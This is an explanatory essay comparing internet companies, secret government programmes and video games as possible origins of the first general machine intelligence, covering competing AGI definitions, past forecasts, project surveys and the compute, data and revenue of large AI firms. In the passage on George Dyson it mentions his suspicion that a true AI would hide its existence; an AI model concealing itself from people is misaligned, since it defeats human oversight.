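# Where the first general machine intelligence might come from: internet companies, secret government programmes and video games

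## What counts as the first general machine intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Unlike a program that only plays chess, it could also draft a contract, plan a house move and learn an unfamiliar card game. Several leading AI companies have made building AGI their stated goal, and forecasters have argued for decades about where the first one would come from. Three common answers are a commercial internet company, a secret military or intelligence programme, and work on video games.

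Comparing those answers requires some agreement on what would count as general machine intelligence, and the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) gives little help. Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined it in 1997 in a paper on military technologies. He meant systems that rival the human brain and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper soon fell into obscurity, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase and suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Legg and Goertzel wanted a name that would set their ambition apart from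 programs that could do only one thing. That purpose didn't require a threshold for what counts as AGI, which became a problem when people later wanted one.

### Work, ability and effect on research

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave an economic definition in its 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One advantage of this definition is that paid work has a price. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, point out that some abilities most people would call intelligent, such as artistic or emotional ones, have no clear market value. They add that a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, so a licensing law could delay "AGI" by years even if the machine stayed the same. Much valuable work is also physical, and if plumbing and nursing count, "most" may require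 good robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

"Levels of AGI", a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring ability along two dimensions. Depth, or performance, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is how many tasks it does that well. The scale for depth starts at "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "Expert" at least the 90th, followed by "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, not that of all adults. To earn a level as a general system, a machine must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new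 skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are not required.

Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term. They place OpenAI's economic threshold higher, at "Exceptional". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI because they were so broad, a view that Morris and colleagues place at the low end of the scale, under "Emerging". The scale therefore allows at least three different arrival dates for AGI, depending on the threshold chosen.

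Google DeepMind has since changed the standard somewhat. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That group is less demanding than people skilled at the task. But a high average across the faculties is not enough, because a system with a serious weakness in even one will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

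A third approach is to measure how much a system speeds up AI research, regardless of how broad its abilities are. AIR-10, a threshold coined for the forecasting workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, is a system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. Speeding up work on better chips or on the engineering of large training runs does not count. The workshop's organisers described a possible test. Research teams would be randomly assigned to work either for ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 or for one week with the candidate system, and judges would rate the results without knowing which team had which. The organisers concede that nobody may ever run this experiment, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide on looser evidence.

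AIR-10 is the most precise of the three and the furthest from the ordinary meaning of "general". In principle, a system could pass it while being hopeless at everything except AI research. The argument for using it anyway is that such a system might quickly produce the other abilities.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills and gives no credit for what it already knows. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It applies five families of definition to the same evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under ability scales like DeepMind's, psychometric tests and Chollet's approach. It could not be judged under economic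 definitions because there was too little data on labour substitution. One person did all the scoring, so the individual ratings deserve only modest weight, but they show that the answer can depend on the definition even when the evidence is the same.

### One machine, three dates

Suppose a small independent laboratory finishes training a system called Heron in March of year one. With Heron's help, a team does AI research in one week that used to take ten weeks, so the laboratory has AIR-10. Outside that field, Heron is erratic. It loses track of projects that run for more than a few days, misreads floor plans and falls for simple scams. The median skilled adult still beats it at most things, so it remains "Emerging" on DeepMind's scale.

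In the summer of year two, a search company buys the laboratory. That November, a new version of Heron matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, which makes it "Competent AGI". Employers still keep their best people, because they want a better lawyer than the median for a hard case. In year four, the government becomes alarmed and takes over the project. In year five, Heron outperforms people at most economically valuable work and meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

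In the story, whether an independent laboratory, a search company or a government built the first AGI depends on the definition of AGI, and nobody has the facts wrong.

The order of the dates is not fixed either. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that AI able to automate AI research could come before AI able to do most other jobs, which is how Heron develops. The reverse is also possible, because a machine might equal the median skilled adult at nearly everything and still add little to the best research teams, whose members are far above the median.

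### Built, released, recognised

Even with the definition settled, "first" can refer to three different events. The earliest is building the system. Morris and colleagues hold that a system should qualify once somebody has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. But the date of building can be unclear. Burnell and colleagues want testers to assess a whole system, including the tools and software around the model. A model might then exist for months before somebody writes the software that lets it pass, and Todd would say that AGI did not exist until then.

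A general machine intelligence would be released some time after it was built, if at all. 董 reports in *OpenAI押注Astra*, citing an article in *TIME*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed the model Astra to large customers in early August 2026, about a month before the public could use it. According to the same report, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of the year. A commercial developer has reason to keep the delay before release short, because products bring in money, but a secret programme might never release anything.

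Whether a system counts as the first general machine intelligence depends on who decides, and for several years a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on that decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. At first, OpenAI's non-profit board reportedly had the power to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the later changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the 2023 agreement, according to press reports, AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the claim. In April 2026 the two companies made their payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison took the clause to be dead.

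No such referee exists for the world at large. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" in September 2026, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". People can also decide in retrospect that AGI had already arrived. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas now dates AGI to the first large language models, and anyone persuaded by his argument has to move the event back by several years.

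For a question about institutions, the building date matters most. Unfortunately outsiders usually see only the later two.

### What "came from" can mean

Military agencies, universities, companies and civilian government bodies all helped create the internet, though people often say it came from the US military. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, and a private firm in Massachusetts, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the switching machines under contract. The first message, in October 1969, went from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the Stanford Research Institute. Paul Baran, at a think tank working for the US Air Force, and Donald Davies, at a British government laboratory, had separately thought of splitting messages into packets. In 1974 Vinton Cerf, at Stanford, and Robert Kahn, at the Defense Department agency,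 published the design that let separate networks join into one. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, later paid for the main American backbone. Companies took over that job in 1995 and extended the network to billions of people.

"The military", "the universities" and "private companies" are all defensible answers to the question of where the first general machine intelligence came from. The question can mean where people built it, who controlled it (who could start it, stop it and decide on its use), or where its ingredients originated.

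The organisers of the AIR-10 workshop count a project as government-led only if the state decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. A project can meet both conditions even if a company's own staff do all the training in the company's own buildings. A president who could halt a company's training run but never acquired the model would not be leading the project in this sense, and neither would a government that received a copy by law after playing no part in the training.

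The ideas, data, chips and training tasks behind a modern AI system rarely all come from one place.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run a model, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations. For language models a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A chip doing a hundred trillion operations a second would need a century for that. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and whoever cannot pay for them cannot take part.

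Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of text, most of it from the internet, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's account, that predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so training on this narrow task produces broad ability. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, replies that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet to gain broad ability.

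Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A program playing a video game tries button presses, and training makes the presses that led to a higher score more likely next time. The program doesn't need to be shown how to play well. The method also works on a language model after pretraining. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training strengthens the lines of reasoning that ended in a correct one. The method needs some way of keeping score, which games already have.

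### The three settings

A setting here means a kind of institution, distinguished by who pays, who decides and who may see the results. In a commercial internet company, customers and investors provide the money, executives decide, and the public sees the products but often not the methods. The largest are platform companies such as Google, Meta and Tencent, which run services for very many users. In a classified programme, the state pays, officials decide, and only people with clearance see any of the work. In games work, a studio or research laboratory pays and decides, and the system trains on tasks from games.

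Real organisations can belong to more than one of these settings. DeepMind became known for programs that taught themselves to play Atari games, and Google has owned it since 2014, so its work belongs to both the video game and internet company settings. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts make the state a customer but do not by themselves let officials decide when a training run starts, though a different contract could.

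Video games fit the scheme less well than internet companies and secret government programmes do. The claim that AGI will come from video games can mean that a games studio will build it, but more often it means that a machine built by someone else will include abilities or methods developed in games. That claim could be true even if Google or the Pentagon owned the machine.

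## What did earlier forecasters expect?

Secret government programmes entered the discussion largely through fiction. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer in charge of America's nuclear weapons starts exchanging data with its Soviet counterpart, and the two merge into one mind within minutes. In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), the first self-aware computer system begins as a project at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Officials cancel the project but accidentally leave some code behind, which grows over the years. *The End Is A.I*, an article in the magazine Popular Science, complains that the writers of such stories skip the one moment that needs explaining.

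Internet companies became candidates around 2000, when one of Google's founders began describing AI as the final version of his search engine. Some AI researchers favoured video games, notably John Laird and Michael van Lent, who argued at about the same time that games were the best place to work on human-level AI.

Some forecasters expected intelligence to arise by accident in a system built for another purpose, while others expected somebody to build it deliberately. An accident could happen wherever the largest or busiest system was, but a deliberate project needs an institution that will fund it, possibly for many years.

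### Machines that wake up

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, also argued for an accidental origin in his nonfiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: a computer that is "awake", a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain.

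On the network route, the intelligence would consist of the network together with its users. Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than the other human-machine tools he listed and might reach that point first. His example was Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, whose members helped computer administrators with problems too complicated for any one person to solve. Such a system is hard to count as a general machine intelligence because humans supply much of the intelligence. It would also have no single builder or owner.

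Vinge thought a deliberate AI project could also surprise its researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. But he also expected the software to require many false starts and much experimentation, so even he didn't think powerful hardware would be enough.

Annalee Newitz later applied the idea to particular systems in *The Unexpected Places Where Artificial Intelligence Will Emerge*, an essay for Gizmodo. The essay lists war robots because intelligence might depend on having a body, a view Newitz attributes to the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. It includes Google Search because its servers hold many examples of what people find relevant and how they group things. The recommendation engines of Netflix and Amazon have to work out what people want, which is part of how an infant becomes a person.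 Spam filters have to read and to keep up with people trying to fool them. The essay also lists the NSA's surveillance system, which combines social networks, financial transactions, cameras and voice communications to predict who might commit a crime.

Newitz also includes automated trading systems and space probes, which must act alone because signals from Earth take so long to reach them. Newitz offers the list, which doesn't include video games, as a set of possibilities, and much of the support for it comes from novels and television.

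### Machines that somebody means to build

In October 2000 an interviewer asked Google co-founder Larry Page what he would be doing in ten or twenty years. Page replied that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google", according to the transcript in Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. He said a perfect search engine would have to understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, and that it could answer any question because almost everything was on the web. Google was "nowhere near" that, he said, but could get closer step by step, and this was basically what the company worked on.

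Page returned to the subject several times. O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a book about Google's founders, reports that he told an audience at Stanford in 2002 that Google's mission would be complete only when its search engine was "AI-complete", computer scientists' term for a problem as hard as general AI. He also told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that AI would need a great deal of computation and not especially clever algorithms. He reasoned that human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than a modern operating system, so the program behind a human mind probably isn't very complicated. The comparison leaves out everything a child learns after birth. But developers later made language models more or less by running a fairly short learning program with enormous amounts of computation and training material.

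He was less right about Google, at least if "first" means first to the public. According to *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was 'nowhere near' the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google then scrambled for months to release its own model.

The historian George Dyson heard something similar when he visited Google while it was scanning millions of library books. One of his hosts told him that Google was making the scans "to be read by an AI", not by people (Dyson, 2005, *Turing's Cathedral*). People have quoted the remark ever since, but it came from one unnamed employee and is not a statement of company policy. It does fit Page's claim that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale.

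Dyson leaned partly towards the view that machine intelligence would arise by accident. He expected that once search engines had mapped the digital world, pieces of code would "inevitably" colonise the map and start acting on what they found there. He also suspected that a true AI would hide its existence, but admitted that nobody could test this.

Ben Goertzel's company Webmind tried to combine design with emergence. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, describes its plan to build a program that could read the internet, understand much of it and put new information back. Goertzel expected this to turn the whole network into a new form of intelligence, which he called the global brain. The program consisted of many small software agents, with groups specialising in reasoning, language, learning and motivation.

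At its peak, Webmind Inc. had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. By early 2001 they had written more than 750,000 lines of code, with hundreds of interacting settings that needed tuning. The program ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. The company had scheduled completion for mid-2002, but it ran out of money in April 2001. Google already had a product that advertisers paid for, whereas Webmind had to invent products, including a stock market predictor and a text classifier, to fund a machine whose completion date kept slipping.

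### What a spam filter learns

The argument for an accident is roughly that a brain is a very large network of simple parts, computer networks are becoming very large too, and large networks do things that nobody planned, which might include thinking.

Large networks can behave unexpectedly. Newitz points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when huge numbers of split-second automated trades caused a sudden fall in share prices. But the crash was only destructive, and most unplanned behaviour is useless or harmful. For intelligence to appear, something has to favour intelligent behaviour. Natural selection did this for animals, and a training signal, such as the score in a video game, does it in machine learning. Connecting another million computers to the internet adds capacity but no such signal, because the computers aren't changed according to how well the internet as a whole reasons.

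One reply is that a big enough network doesn't need the signal. Dyson quotes I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, as saying in 1958 that a random network, if large enough, "will contain every network that will ever be required". Even if that is true, somebody still has to find the useful network inside the random one. Take only 20 units, each of which may or may not send signals to each of the other 19. There are

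2^(20 × 19) = 2³⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹¹⁴

ways to connect them. Without feedback about which patterns work better, the search is hopeless, and a brain has billions of units.

Newitz's candidates are stronger than a bare network here, because several of them do learn from feedback. The difficulty is what the feedback rewards.

A spam filter is rewarded for putting messages in the right folder. Suppose it can sort 995 of every 1,000 messages correctly using cheap clues, such as the sender's address, suspicious links and thousands of identical copies. A filter that fully understood English, money and human motives could correct at most five more, and its owner would have to pay for that understanding on every message. Further improvement stops being worth the cost long before the filter becomes a general intelligence. The filter also never has to write a letter or carry out a plan, so its training doesn't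 reward those abilities.

Recommendation engines can do well with even less understanding. A standard method gives each viewer a short list of numbers, u, and each film another, f, and predicts the viewer's rating as

u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₖfₖ.

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the ratings that people have already given. One of the numbers may come to track a taste for horror, but the method can learn this from who liked what, without any data on the films' content. Commercial systems may predict clicks, purchases or viewing time instead of ratings. According to a *New York Times* description that O'Reilly reprints, Google's advertising system picked the message each user was likely to respond to. It is often enough to predict that someone will respond, without explaining why.

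The NSA's system may have broader records than anyone else's, but confirmed plots are rare, so it has few correct answers to learn from. Its users also want a list of people to investigate, which is a much narrower product than an understanding of those people.

Webmind's Market Predictor used news and other text to forecast prices, and the staff hoped that it could also pick the best messages from financial discussion boards. It did this badly. A hundred posts on one day complaining about Microsoft might help predict the share price, but nobody would want to read them. The patterns the program had found for predicting prices were of little use for picking messages.

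In Popular Science, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argued against accidental AI from a programmer's experience. New code, he said, does not work perfectly the first time and then improve itself to godhood. That objection still seems sound against imitations of the Skynet story, in which a military system simply "got smart". But Naam also said that the field was only producing better specialised systems. That claim now looks wrong, since the Gemini model that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes worked with text, images, audio, video and computer code.

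The accident argument was still right that predicting human behaviour from vast records can require broad knowledge. An aunt might receive an email in which her nephew, stranded abroad, asks for money. To judge it perfectly, a spam filter would need to know about families, travel, banks and fraud, and perhaps about this particular nephew. Spam filters can usually work well enough without such knowledge, but it is much more useful for predicting the text itself, as language models do in pretraining. Webmind had also tried to learn language from patterns in text, but this worked poorly, and the company fell back on rules that linguists had written. Given what developers later achieved by training on text, Webmind's methods and limited computing power were probably to blame.

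Vinge imagined researchers adjusting parameters until something unexpected happened, and also a computer network waking up. The first scenario was closer to what happened with language models. Their developers have been surprised by what the systems can do, but they chose the training task, assembled the data and paid for the computers. It is therefore clear which institution built each system, even if its abilities may be partly accidental.

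### Asking experts and counting projects

Two surveys bear on the choice between institutions, although neither asked which would get there first.

For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI held in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Eleven respondents were in academia, six of them doctoral students. The others included researchers at companies and independent organisations, and a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

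The respondents considered three possible creators of the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation: an open-source project, the US military and a private, for-profit company. They estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in each case. Four put it above 60% for all three creators. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so most thought the institution mattered, but they disagreed about which one was most dangerous. They disagreed partly because some worried mainly about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it. The choice of institution matters more directly to the second worry.

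The 21 people surveyed at the AGI-09 conference gave median estimates of a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Such a small survey is weak evidence of expert opinion in general, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who attend a conference devoted to AGI are probably unusually optimistic about how soon it will arrive.

The questionnaire also asked the specialists to imagine $100 billion a year in extra funding (a typo turned this into $1 billion on some forms), and their dates moved by only a few years. Several preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, and some thought that huge funding would slow research down. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports scepticism about massive funding, especially if it went to only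 a few approaches. If progress depended on a theoretical breakthrough by a handful of talented people, a small group anywhere might get there first. Page's guess that AI would take "a lot of computation" suggested that institutions with large budgets would have an advantage, and on that point he did better than most of the specialists.

The second survey, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, was done for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched research papers, company and code databases, news articles and project websites for every active attempt to build AGI. They counted a project as active if they found any public evidence of work on it between 2018 and 2020. They found 72 projects and compared them with the 45 found in the 2017 edition.

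The comparison needs care because the 2020 team searched in more places. When they added projects that the first edition had missed, the total for 2017 rose from 45 to 70.

| | 2017, as first counted | 2017, after the wider search | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
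| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government bodies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No formal institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Identifiable military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |

*Projects can belong to two kinds of institution. All three columns use the 2020 survey's classification rules.*

On a like-for-like count, private projects rose from 32 to 39 in three years, while academic projects fell from 21 to 15. Comparing the first and last columns would wrongly suggest that private projects had more than tripled. In 2020, private and publicly traded companies together had 45 of the 72 projects, including Google's DeepMind and groups at Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent.

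Counting projects gives a hobbyist's code repository the same weight as DeepMind. The largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues name the four largest as DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Switzerland. That list was a better guide to what followed than the number of projects, since DeepMind and OpenAI became leading developers of general AI systems.

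Most of the nine military connections were research grants from bodies such as DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, but two projects went further. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense as logical rules, had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies. Soar, a model of human thinking led by John Laird, who also championed video games, had a spin-off company that advertised military uses. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged these uses largely tactical and found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

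The team found military ties in nine of the 72 projects, confirmed that two had none, and could not tell for the other 61. They searched mainly in English. They also left out most work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless a project openly said it was aiming at AGI. Including it all would have made the survey unmanageable, but deep learning is the technique behind today's language models.

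The survey did not cover secret programmes. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had existed in 2017 without being publicly visible, and suggested that about six more might be hidden in 2020. The first six had since become visible, as start-ups usually do when they need customers. A classified programme may never become visible, so this method cannot be used to estimate how many exist.

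How much should the lack of a visible military effort reassure anyone? Suppose that, before reading the survey, someone puts the chance of a major secret programme at 10%, and thinks that such a programme would have an 80% chance of leaving no public trace. Finding no trace should lower the estimate to

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8%.

In that case, the survey would be weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if a programme of that size could hardly avoid leaving traces, for instance by hiring well-known researchers or buying large numbers of chips.

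## What do internet companies have that general intelligence needs?

The argument for internet companies is that they have, or can buy, text for a model to learn from, compute, users who correct its answers, and enough money to pay for successive generations of models. This is fairly easy to check because a commercial internet company publishes accounts, rents out data centres and tries to get as many people as possible to use what it builds, whereas a secret programme might leave no public trace.

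Some of these inputs are harder than others for outsiders to get, and the best known, the text of the web, is probably the easiest.

### Text

Developers measure how well a model predicts the next token by the prediction loss. For a passage of n tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The logarithm makes a confident mistake expensive.

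In this example, two models receive the first two words of the sentence "Unopened insulin belongs in the fridge" and have to predict the other four. Each word counts as one token. Both models have learned English equally well, but only the second has learned how pharmacists store insulin. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | First model's probability | Loss | Second model's probability | Loss |
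|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| belongs | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| fridge | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| **Average** | | **2.20** | | **1.18** |

Grammar doesn't help predict the last word, since "cupboard" would fit just as well. The whole difference between the models comes from a fact about medicine. Researchers often report the same result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is about 9, so on average its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely words. The second model's perplexity is a little over 3.

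The training formula is the same whether a passage is about insulin, a custody dispute or a split sauce, so nobody has to decide in advance which subjects the model should learn. The web covers so many subjects that a text predictor, unlike a spam filter, always has more to learn.

But each fact lowers a model's average loss very little. If insulin storage comes up once every ten million tokens, learning about it lowers the average loss by about 4.1 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0000004. A model learns common words and grammar first because they help with nearly every sentence. It learns rarer facts only if it is large and trains for a long time, so text is of limited use without compute.

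Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a modern system's ability comes from prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki writes that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and measured how fast their scores on an index of abilities rose while perplexity stayed the same. They rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the recent progress among these models seems to have come from outside pretraining, for instance from reinforcement learning. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the closed models of the leading labs.

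The two views are compatible, because reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's scores and still depend on pretraining. A model that can't read a mathematics problem will never produce a correct answer for the training to reinforce.

Internet companies don't own most of the text, however. Anyone with enough storage can copy the public web, and a non-profit, Common Crawl, gives away an archive of it. OpenAI drew most of GPT-3's training text from that archive in 2020, when it had no mass-market product. The platform companies do have exclusive access to private material such as emails, documents and search histories, but privacy law and the risk of driving customers away limit how much of it they can use. Google also has its scans of library books.

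### Compute

The rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six.

Meta published the figures for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

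6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This matches the total Meta reported. Each chip in that run performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years. With 16,000 chips, the run takes about ten weeks if nothing breaks.

As of mid-2026, the largest publicly known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Labs now publish so little about their training that someone may well have finished a larger run.

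Even so, the formula understates what a competitor needs. It covers one successful training run, but not the failed experiments before it or the cost of serving users afterwards. An institution that could afford only one Llama-sized run would have to succeed on its first attempt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for research and experiments rather than final training runs.

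Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including governments, owned the remaining 29%. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by their top speed on low-precision arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice. The data also omit some owners. Another Epoch AI summary of its ownership data puts the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the direction matters more than the exact percentage.

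Four of the five were running huge data centres for shopping, search, social networks or business software well before language models became valuable. They already had the sites, power contracts and engineers, but they had to add chips of a type that manufacturers first developed for video game graphics. Oracle, the fifth, is mainly a business software and cloud company, so it is an internet company only in a loose sense.

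The companies that own AI compute aren't always the ones using it to build general AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use, much of it from competitors. Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs. The ownership figures therefore show who could choose to supply a very large project or refuse to, but not who is running one.

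### Users

A company whose product has a billion users can see which answers people like. One common training method shows a person two answers, A and B, and asks which is better. Developers then train a second model to give every answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce more high-scoring answers.

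Training on human feedback turns a text predictor into something people can use. After pretraining alone, a model given a question may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

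But OpenAI got that result with about 40 contractors, months before ChatGPT had any users, so a university or a defence ministry could hire enough people to do the same work.

More ratings would help, but they contain little information. OpenAI serves around a billion people, by Epoch AI's count. If one in twenty of them rated one answer a week with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI would collect 2.6 billion ratings a year. Meta trained its Llama model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 6,000 times as many, and most tokens carry more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

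A model also can't learn from ratings what the raters don't know. A student who asks for a proof and gets a plausible but wrong one may well click thumbs-up. For mathematics and programming, developers get more reliable feedback from proof-checking software and automated tests, which don't require users.

Only a large user base lets a company see what people are trying to do with its models. The company may notice that thousands of tenants want help with letters to landlords, and that the model keeps citing the wrong country's law. If customers let it keep the data, it can also see whether a programmer kept the suggested code or deleted it an hour later. This information matters more as models take on jobs that last for days, because the web contains many finished programs but few complete records of how someone wrote one. For most of the period so far, though, users have probably contributed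 more to general AI by paying for it than by correcting it.

### Money

Customers have been paying AI companies a lot. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had risen nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

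The platform companies can also draw on older businesses. Google's search business brought in $63.4 billion in the same quarter, while its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The $12 billion difference isn't a surplus, because search has large costs of its own, but few governments could spend $51 billion on computing in three months without a vote.

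Four companies together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Charles Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what each of them expected to spend in all of 2026.

| | Expected in January 2026 | Expected in October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
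| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

AI is the main reason for the increase in spending, though some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

### The loop, and where it can break

Put together, the inputs form a loop:

text and compute → a model → users → revenue and feedback → more compute → a better model.

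At an internet company, each model can help pay for the next, whereas a research grant runs out unless somebody renews it. Computing power can also grow quickly. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power rose even more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt.
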